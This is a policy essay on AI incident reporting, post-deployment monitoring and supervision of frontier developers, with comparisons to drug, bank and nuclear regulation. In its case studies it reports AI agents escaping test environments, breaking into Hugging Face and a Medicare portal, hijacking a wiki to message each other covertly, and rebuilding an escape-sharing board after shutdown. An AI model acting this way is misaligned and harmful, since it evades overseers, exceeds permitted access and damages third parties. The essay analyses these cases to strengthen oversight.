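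What the company learns should feed into its Model Report, the document that tells the AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The first version must state the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. This is a useful discipline, because a developer has to say what evidence would count against it before it has a product to defend. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the argument. Samwald and colleagues give these examples:

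- One of the conditions that the company listed has come about.
- The model's abilities or behaviour have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New findings or better tests suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

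An update of this kind also requires a new full risk assessment, although the company can reuse any parts that still hold. If the company is changing the model itself, it must finish both the update and the assessment before it releases the change. Otherwise, it must finish them within a "reasonable" time. An accident with a competitor's model can therefore reopen the assessment, as can a new way around safeguards if it is serious enough, which the company judges first.

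The chapter adds a fixed timetable as a backstop. A company must send an updated report on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model counts as no riskier than a safe reference model. An older model may drop off this timetable once the company has released more capable ones, even if millions of people still use it. It would then get a new assessment only if one of the listed events occurred.

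The AI Office normally receives each update within five business days, without having to ask. In this respect the Code is stronger than Article 72, which leaves the results with the provider.

### What surveillance found after drug approvals

Neither set of duties has a long enough record to show what it will catch, but the monitoring of medicines does. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications up to February 2017. They found 123 such events, affecting 71 of the products (32%). The median time from approval to a first event was 4.2 years.

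Only three of those events were withdrawals. Surveillance usually led the FDA to warn doctors and patients about a drug instead. The study counted regulatory actions, so it missed any harm that nobody detected. A later warning also doesn't prove that the FDA was wrong to approve the drug. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers pointed out that most of the trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

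Events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which relies on early signs of benefit, and among those the FDA approved close to its deadline. Both results suggest that hurried reviews, or reviews based on less evidence, leave more problems for surveillance to find. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events, perhaps because the simplest applications are also the quickest to review. A later study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69%. It also counted ordinary new label warnings, which made up most of the total, so the figure isn't comparable with the earlier 32%.

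The studies that regulators order after approval have a much worse record. According to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, 30% of the 1,636 required studies still open in September 2024 had fallen behind their original schedule or ended early. Of the 316 studies the agency ordered in fiscal year 2018, firms had fulfilled 35% by then, 24% were late, and the agency had released firms from another 20%. Firms also failed to submit 101 of the 750 annual progress reports due in fiscal year 2024.

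Studies in children show how long the delays can last. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, examined 222 required studies that were due by the end of 2024. Firms had completed 24% by the original deadline and 55% in all. Results took an average of 5.7 years to reach the label when they supported a drug's use in children, and 8.3 years when they showed a lack of safety or benefit. Firms have a commercial reason to report favorable results quickly, although we can't tell from the public data why particular studies were late. McGonigle and colleagues also note that the FDA has few ways to enforce these requirements once a drug is on sale.

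Drug companies also miss deadlines for follow-up studies in Europe. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compared cancer drugs whose approval in Europe or the United States required further studies. By December 2018, firms had met all their obligations for half of the European approvals, but on time for only one. In the United States, they had met them on time for 5 of 17 approvals and late for another 8.

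For AI, this record supports surveillance, but it is a poor argument for releasing a system on the promise of later studies. Most users would probably have moved on from a frontier model after 4.2 years, but monitoring could work much faster for AI than for medicines if the developer knows what to look for. A developer may have millions of conversations to examine on the first day, while a drug company relies heavily on doctors to recognise and report side effects.

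### Testing AI incidents against the rules

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) looked for evidence of monitoring in real AI failures. They began with 1,365 records in the public AI Incident Database and kept those from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after release. They excluded malicious misuse, scams, misinformation and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents.

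The researchers then used automated coding to search the reports and other data on each incident for signs that somebody had followed nine provisions. These came from the AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For example, words such as "recall" or "shutdown" counted as evidence that a system had been taken out of use. For each provision that applied, the researchers classed the incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

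In 77.1% of the 480 incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. In 57.5%, the system was recalled, suspended or removed, though typically after harm and under outside pressure. The GDPR applied to 219 incidents, but for 92.2% of those there was too little public information to judge compliance. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed 456 of the incidents, and internal monitoring caught the other 24. Of those 24, 87.5% were rated at least partially compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

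The 77.1% figure does not measure lawbreaking, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun. It is also a poor measure of monitoring, since news stories about a chatbot's bad advice seldom include what the company was tracking internally. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing public evidence may reflect poor reporting rather than a failure of governance. They have not yet checked their automated coding against expert judgement.

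The study places most emphasis on the gap between 87.5% and 5.3%, which it presents as a sign that internal monitoring goes with better compliance. It cautions that 24 cases are few and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. A more basic problem is that its coding for Article 72 was partly based on how each incident came to light, so an incident that a company had caught itself was more likely to count as compliant. The comparison is therefore partly circular and is weak evidence of what monitoring achieves.

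The count of incidents by who found them is more informative. It probably overstates the role of outsiders, because a fault that a company finds and quietly fixes may never enter a public database. But outsiders found hundreds of failures, and a regulator that relied only on providers for information could have missed many of them.

### Agents and the limits of a file

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU AI Act suits AI agents badly because its drafters had more conventional AI in mind. The Act relies heavily on conformity assessment before release and on providers' disclosures. This approach assumes that a system has clear boundaries at release, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role.

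In one example, Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a vending machine. In the first trial, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version with better tools did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then went to the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A safety file written after the second office trial would have described the system as fairly competent at running a shop and missed these later failures.

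Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that rules built around a single model or system will miss risks that come from the setting where an agent works. Disclosure by providers also doesn't establish who is responsible when several companies build and run an agent together, and occasional checks don't enable a regulator to follow what agents do and intervene. They add that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. A general office assistant that books travel and pays invoices might therefore fall outside Article 72.

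The criticism is fair for the high-risk track, where monitoring supplements an assessment of one product for one purpose. It is weaker against the Code, under which new tools, new uses and near misses can trigger a new assessment. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves credit the Code with extensive measures against misuse. But the regulator still depends on the developer's account of what happened, unless its own inspectors have direct access.

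### What providers cannot see

Detailed logs of everything users do would make monitoring easier, but they would also record people's illnesses, quarrels and business secrets. As a compromise, the Code suggests analysing logs and metadata with techniques that protect privacy. A developer could then spot a sudden rise in questions about a certain poison without reading everyone's conversations, but it might struggle to tell whether a user was a worried parent or someone planning a poisoning. Deleting logs early can also make slow-emerging harms harder to investigate. Bias in hiring, for example, may take years to become visible, and by then a deployer that keeps its logs for only the six-month minimum will have lost the early evidence.

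Deployers often hold the data that would show whether a system did harm. When a retailer uses software to rank job applicants, the software's provider may see the scores, but only the retailer knows whom it hired and how they performed. Article 72 of the EU AI Act lets the provider use data that deployers supply, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant". Neither gives the provider a general right to the deployer's records. A retailer that suspects its hiring was discriminatory has good reason to withhold its records, so a provider that needs them should secure access in the sales contract. The developer of a general-purpose model may know even less. It can see the requests that a customer's agent sends to the model, but not necessarily what the agent then does inside the customer's network.

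A developer that publishes a model's parameters receives no logs from other people's copies and can't correct them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. Article 72 would still cover an open-source hiring tool, though its provider would depend largely on what users chose to report. Publication lets outside researchers study the model without asking permission, and the Code accepts it as one way to give evaluators access. These researchers may well find a dangerous flaw, but they won't learn from the model how many people are already exploiting it.

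## Duties to report serious incidents

Providers keep most of what they learn from monitoring in their own files. A duty to report serious incidents gets some of it to the authorities while they can still act. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, argued for such a duty. It was written by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had set up after vetoing a stricter AI bill. The report argued that even well-designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, so governments need to find out what goes wrong once people are using the models. It also argued that incident reports would show officials which harms existing law covered and where it had gaps. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), California's frontier AI law of that year set out to implement the group's recommendations.

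### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting law must specify who reports, what triggers a report, when the deadline starts to run, what the report contains, who sees it and what the authority must then do. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred, or to the AI Office if that office supervises the system. A deployer that spots a serious incident must tell the provider first and then the authority.

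The trigger is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters because AI systems often do harm through a human decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that misreads a scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The draft's test is whether the harm would have happened, or would probably have happened, without the malfunction. Another example is recruitment software that discards good candidates because of their gender or ethnicity before the employer sees them. The software's provider still has a duty to report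 this, even though a person made the final choice.

Other parts of the definition are narrow. Disruption, for example, counts only if it is irreversible. The draft's examples include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure and the permanent loss of patient records. If a faulty AI system blacked out a region for a day and the grid then recovered fully, the provider would have to report it only if the blackout had also caused one of the other harms, such as a death.

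The Act doesn't say that a breach of fundamental rights must be serious to be reported, but the Commission's draft would limit reports to breaches that interfere with rights significantly and on a large scale. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. But a provider may not recognise a large-scale failure until it has seen several individual cases, and under the draft it would not have to report those cases.

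The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It must do so within a deadline, usually 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, even if it is still investigating. "Where applicable", the deadline is counted from the day the deployer becomes aware. If the facts are still unclear, the provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

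After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, even if the change is an urgent fix for a dangerous fault. The draft gives software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files as examples of such changes.

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and must notify the Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not it has acted. Seven days is short if the first report is incomplete, and an authority without its own technical staff might have little information beyond the provider's first guess.

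These reporting duties are untested in practice because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The Commission had to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but it published a draft and a reporting template eight weeks late. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft.

### Deadlines for frontier developers

The duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk is already in force and is much shorter. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay", and to report possible corrective measures. Reports go to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

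Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents without "undue delay". It also adds a category missing from the Act's definition, the serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories have five days to report. A report should describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, the company's response and the root cause. It should also mention related patterns from monitoring, which can include near misses. While the incident is unresolved, the company updates its report at least every four weeks, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in outside sources, such as news and research papers.

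The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are unauthorised access to a model's parameters and loss of control of a model, if either results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where catastrophic means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The fourth, which does not require any harm, is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

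New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies these definitions (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*). It differs mainly in its reporting deadline, which is 72 hours (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026).

| Rule | General deadline | Shorter deadlines | When the clock starts | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | When the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident | Take appropriate measures within 7 days and notify the Commission |
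| AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | "Without undue delay" | None | Not specified | No deadline |
| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | When the company becomes aware of its model's involvement | No deadline |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident | Review the report; no deadline |
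| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | Review the report; no deadline |

A "widespread infringement" is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states. Article 73 applies only if the breach is also a serious incident.

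New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's and better designed. In California, a developer has to report within 15 days of "discovering" an incident, and could argue that it discovered nothing until its investigation ended. In New York, the period starts when the developer has good grounds to believe that an incident has occurred. The 24-hour deadline in both states is less strict than it looks, because it applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident. For three of the four kinds of incident, harm has already happened by then, so the deadline mostly speeds up warnings about what might happen next.

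Both states' reporting forms cover only the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Both states exempt the reports from public-records law and promise annual summaries without names, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Because there are so few frontier developers, those summaries may have to be vague to hide which company was involved. The penalties are also modest. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company it classes as a large frontier developer. In New York, failing to report breaks the law, but the New York State Senate's text gives private individuals no right to sue over it.

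### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but commentators disagree about whether it had to.

OpenAI provides models with systemic risk, so Article 55 binds it in general, but OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was a research model it had never released. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the Centre for European Policy, concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty for two reasons. Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider this incident reportable but warn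 that future ones may not be. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues more generally that the Act may cover models that a company never releases.

The Act's wording gives some support to both sides. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for trials a company plans to run outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had meant to keep this test inside one. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to any product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This implies that the duties cover some internal uses, but it doesn't settle whether a security test is one of them. If only unreleased models took part, Küsters's reading of the exemption is the more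 natural one. If a released model was also involved, which the word "chiefly" leaves open, the argument for exemption is much weaker.

Reporting duties also depend on what counts as a serious incident. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that the break-in arguably falls outside the Act's definition because it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no breach of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The Code is clearer, and OpenAI has signed it in full. An attack on another company's systems looks like the kind of breach that signatories have five days to report. A company that hadn't signed could insist on the Act's narrower list.

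Causation is easy to establish here because the models carried out the attack themselves. Timing is harder to judge from outside because Article 55 doesn't require anyone to publish when a company became aware of an incident or when it reported it. According to Fischer and Presta, the Commission found the contents of OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Commission's later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for more information.

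California's law covers unreleased models, because it applies from the start of training and its reporting form includes a question about internal use. But according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold. The attack may therefore have fallen outside the EU duty because the model was unreleased, and it fell below California's threshold because the harm was too small.

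### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in spring 2026 and used it to pass messages to each other, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission later confirmed receiving a report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it.

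The trigger is the weakest element here. Nothing was stolen, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. Eighteen thousand unwanted posts on an abandoned site are a nuisance to its owner, but hardly serious harm to property in the ordinary sense. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches might apply if the agents broke into the site, but it fits poorly if they simply posted on pages that anyone could edit. If no category applies, none of the Code's fixed deadlines apply either.

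Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has publicly said whether the agents ran on a model that was on the market, so the question about unreleased models comes up again. Outsiders also can't tell whether the report was late. Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything in public, but the duty is to tell the AI Office, and OpenAI may have done that earlier. The Commission does seem to read the reports it receives. Its spokesperson said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

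OpenAI may have filed its report without believing it was obliged to, because filing was easier than arguing or because the incident was already becoming public. After another recent incident, involving RubyGems, a library of software for programmers, the Commission told Euractiv that it was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Because the reporting threshold is so unclear, the company largely decides for itself which incidents to report.

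### The Medicare portal

Australia's case shows how long reporting can take when no AI law sets a deadline. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament.

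OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and several national security and AI bodies learned of the incident nine days after the email. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose the breach, ABC News reported.

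The email came 83 days after the breach. Based on the dates in the documents, OpenAI may not have known about the breach for the first 54 of those days, in which case a reporting deadline would not yet have started. A five-day limit starting on 12 August would have brought the email forward by 24 days, and a two-day limit by 27. Faster detection could have saved far more time than shortening the deadline from five days to two.

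OpenAI has apologised and said that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting until its internal investigation was complete. Article 73 addresses that mistake by allowing incomplete first reports. Governments can also easily fix the delay on their side by telling developers where to send urgent reports and assigning staff to read them.

### Triggers that wait for harm

Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the American states' definition of a critical safety incident. The definition is narrow partly by design. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, the bill's sponsors responded to opponents' concerns partly by limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". As a result, a developer whose frontier model's parameters were stolen would have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft unless somebody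 got hurt, and the thief might have been using the model for a year by then.

A threshold of this kind fits badly with the case for adverse event reporting. According to SB 53's own findings, timely reports help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. A capability can emerge before it hurts anyone, which is when a report is most useful.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents to include both events that cause harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Aviation shows why near misses matter. In 1974, a United crew narrowly avoided hitting a mountain on the approach to Washington. United warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines, and six weeks later a TWA airliner hit the same mountain on the same approach. The US government set up a national system for reporting near misses soon afterwards.

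A warning sign also preceded the Hugging Face break-in. Küsters, drawing on a conference talk by two OpenAI staff, recounts that agents in separate test runs had turned an internal software tool into a shared message board, where they exchanged ways to escape. OpenAI found the board and shut it down before the agents reached Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI had been harmed yet, and none of the laws above would clearly have required a report. If OpenAI had told a regulator then, the regulator could have asked whether other developers' agents were doing the same thing. This might not have prevented the attack, because the agents needed only a few more steps.

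The main argument against a duty to report near misses is that it could produce too many reports. If one agent run in a million produced a near miss, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, and a small office could miss the important ones. Companies might also look less hard for problems they would have to report. A workable duty would need its own threshold. It might require individual reports when a model gets outside its test environment, defeats a safeguard or reaches someone else's systems, and only totals for failed attempts. The Code already allows for totals, but only as part of a report on a serious incident.

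New York may be able to require more reporting without a new statute. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets the state's AI office consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It's uncertain whether this power covers near misses, because the law elsewhere defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

### Why reports don't arrive

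The best data on under-reporting come from medicine. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. Even in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

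Rates like these make it hard to count harms from reports. A hundred reports would represent about 560 cases if 82% of cases go unreported, and 5,000 if 98% do. A rise in reports may mean that a product has become more dangerous or only that people have become more willing to report. Reports are much more useful for detecting a new kind of problem, because a handful may be enough.

We shouldn't apply the 94% figure directly to frontier AI. Most of the studies covered doctors, who are busy, often have no legal duty to report, and can't always tell a side effect from the illness. A frontier developer has logs, specialist staff and, in some places, a legal duty to report. Doctors are more like AI's deployers and users, who may see the harm but not realise that a model caused it.

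Developers also miss incidents. OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the use of the wiki or the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in came to light when unusually heavy model traffic caused an outage. A retrospective review found the Medicare breach nearly two months later. Three cases can't establish how often developers miss incidents, but they are consistent with the 480 incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues examined, most of which outsiders had revealed.

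Companies may also keep quiet about what they do know, because a report can become evidence against them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes safe harbours that would protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. The Commission offers weaker protection. Its template for frontier models says, according to act legal, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that doesn't stop a victim from suing over what the report reveals.

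Fischer and Presta point out that the main US federal law against hacking requires proof that somebody intentionally gained access without authorisation, which is hard to show when an AI system acted by itself. They conclude that companies are mostly not responsible for such break-ins. If they are right, fear of this law does little to justify staying silent about an incident. Companies still have good reasons to say as little as they can, including the risk of lawsuits under other laws, lost customers and embarrassment.

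In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. They report to NASA rather than to the regulator that could punish them, and NASA removes their names. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could protect a company from penalties for what it reports early and honestly, while leaving victims free to claim compensation. Broader protection would be harder to defend, because a careless developer could report an attack it should have prevented and escape the consequences.

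Frontier AI has far fewer companies than aviation has pilots, so removing names from reports would protect the companies less. Another option is to raise the penalty for not reporting. The Commission can already fine a provider that supplies incomplete information, but a large penalty works only if the authority has some chance of finding out about the incident. Protected disclosures by employees, public reporting channels and outside researchers are therefore useful even where developers have a strict legal duty to report. SB 53 protects some employees who disclose catastrophic risks and requires California to accept incident reports from members of the public.

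### Investigation after the report

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and trying out safe harbours. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. At present, developers usually investigate their own incidents. OpenAI voluntarily let METR examine the Hugging Face break-in, but GovAI says the limited scope of such investigations has left important questions unanswered. Küsters draws a comparison with aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones. An AI investigator with a similar remit could examine an incident without first settling whether the model was legally on the market.

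Investigators also need evidence, so GovAI proposes specifying which data developers must preserve and requiring more reliable ways to trace actions to the agent that took them. A hacked company can't notify the right developer or regulator if all it can see is an unfamiliar program on its network. Both measures would add to the privacy problems of detailed logs.

GovAI would require developers to plan a fix for each failure, have someone check that they carry it out, and share the lessons across the industry. The EU doesn't require developers to share lessons routinely, so a competitor might not learn of a weakness until its own agents exploit it. Checking matters because a first repair may not last. After OpenAI shut down its agents' message board and closed the vulnerabilities behind it, a model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days.

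## Supervisors with continuing access to developers

Supervisors could read a developer's internal files, question its staff and ask for changes while a problem was still small. They wouldn't have to wait for an incident report, which reaches the state only after something has gone wrong and is usually in the developer's own words. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for GovAI, Wills calls supervision an especially promising way to regulate frontier AI.

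### Access, discretion and a conditional ban

Supervision, as Wills describes it, combines two powers. The first is access to information that the company doesn't publish, without having to open a formal investigation. Supervisors can review documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at any level and ask for more data. The second is discretion over what to do next. A supervisor might give informal advice, require a change in how the company works, delay a product or start formal enforcement. Supervisors need both powers to make informed decisions and act on them.

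Both powers would rest on a law forbidding an activity, such as training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. This resembles a licence, and Wills would let supervisors revoke licences in extreme cases. But a drug company gets permission by showing that its product is safe enough, whereas a developer under Wills's proposal would get it by giving supervisors access. Nobody would have to settle beforehand what would prove a frontier model safe, which suits the view of alignment as a risk to manage. However, much of the burden of proof would return to the state, because officials who wanted to stop a project would have to find the reason themselves.

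Wills expects supervisors at first to collect regular reports on developers' activities, safety measures and test results, and to spread good practices among developers. They would delay a release or demand changes only if they found serious risks. They could also influence the order in which people get a new model, so that institutions critical to safety had time to adapt. For example, a model unusually good at finding software flaws might go first to the people who maintain hospital and power-grid software.

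Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), sets three conditions for using supervision: no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three. The first is hard to establish because no country has tried licensing, liability or incident reporting on frontier models for long. Anyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously will probably accept the second. The third depends on how well supervisors perform, and bank supervisors have one of the longest records.

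### A year of bank supervision

The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team of supervisors to each of the largest American banks. Each year the team writes a plan of what to examine and when. If the bank has just bought a rival, the plan might include a close look at how the bank is merging the two computer systems.

Most of the work after that is reading. Large banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on their business lines, risks and internal controls. Supervisors look for changes, such as a sudden outflow of deposits, and raise their questions at regular meetings with managers and directors. In these meetings they can learn things that the standard reports don't cover. For example, a supervisor can ask an executive why a risky decision seemed acceptable, and notice if the answer is poor.

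The team sometimes examines one subject in depth. It requests documents, tests samples of the bank's data and checks whether controls work as the bank claims. The Fed also examines the same subject at several banks at once, which can expose an outlier or a weakness they all share. Supervisors mainly judge how well the bank manages its risks and leave business decisions to its managers, but they check the underlying data if they doubt what the bank has told them.

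When supervisors find a weakness at a bank, they put it in writing. The Fed calls an ordinary finding a "matter requiring attention" and an urgent one a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank responds with a plan to fix the problem and a date for completing it, and the supervisors check the fix before closing the finding. They also give the bank confidential ratings in areas such as management and liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when customers want it).

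If the bank doesn't fix the problem, the supervisors can lower its ratings, which may limit its expansion. They can also ask its board to sign a memorandum of understanding, a private promise to fix specific problems, or they can issue a legally binding public order. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff opened accounts that customers never asked for, the Fed barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and controls. The cap lasted more than seven years.

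### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. They have offices on site, tour the control room, watch tests and repairs, and follow up the faults that the plant records. Specialists visit to cover subjects such as radiation protection. NRC rules have long required plants to give resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, and have forbidden plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way.

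The NRC also ties its response more closely to its findings than the Fed does. Under a system it introduced in 2000, it grades findings green, white, yellow or red by their importance for safety. A published table shows how much extra scrutiny follows from each combination of grades, up to an order to shut the plant down. Most of these results are public, while the Fed keeps its bank ratings secret.

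Resident inspectors can still miss problems. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate a hole in the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, although the NRC had residents on site. When workers discovered the hole in March 2002, only a thin stainless-steel lining remained at that spot to contain the reactor's pressure.

Stationing inspectors on site makes sense when the danger is in physical equipment such as pipes and valves. A bank's risks are mostly in its records, and British supervisors tend not to keep staff permanently at the banks they oversee. AI developers are closer to banks in this respect. Their supervisors could do most of their reading from a government office and go to the company for work that involves a model's parameters.

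### The same year at an AI developer

No regulator has yet supervised an AI developer in this way, but most of the cycle would apply to AI developers too. A team assigned to one company might begin its year with a plan to examine how the company contains agents during tests, who can copy its models' parameters, and how far it relies on AI to do its research.

The company could report each week how much computing power its largest training runs had used, how many agents were working inside the company and with what permissions, and which alarms its monitoring systems had raised. These reports would be far more frequent than the six-monthly updates in the EU's Code of Practice. The supervisory team would meet the heads of safety and security, and also more junior engineers, who may know about a problem before it appears in any report.

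For a full examination, supervisors would want whatever evidence the company's own safety staff relied on. This would usually include chains of thought, anonymised logs and a version of the model with its refusals removed. If a safety test gave a surprisingly good result, supervisors could repeat it. They might need the training data if they suspected tampering. They would seldom need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

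This access would add most during internal deployment. By the time a model is checked at release, the company's staff may have used it for months to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Wills points out that supervisors could learn of new capabilities that a developer had not yet announced, and could watch how it used its own AI tools. In September 2026, a coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally as well as externally. A single test before internal deployment would still leave a gap, because internal use often has no launch date. For example, five researchers might try a model, then five hundred, and later someone might give it permission to run other agents.

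Supervisors who received regular reports could have learned of the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI's own monitoring missed the break-in itself, and supervisors who depend on a company's records will usually miss what the company failed to record.

### Five reasons for the expense

Supervision this close is expensive, so few industries have it. Five factors help explain why banks and nuclear plants do.

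One reason to give supervisors continuing access is that it makes regulation harder to game. A company that knows exactly what a regulator will measure can improve its results without reducing the risk. Banks have a long history of doing this, and AI developers also have a lot of money at stake. A company can't prepare as easily for a supervisor who may ask for anything.

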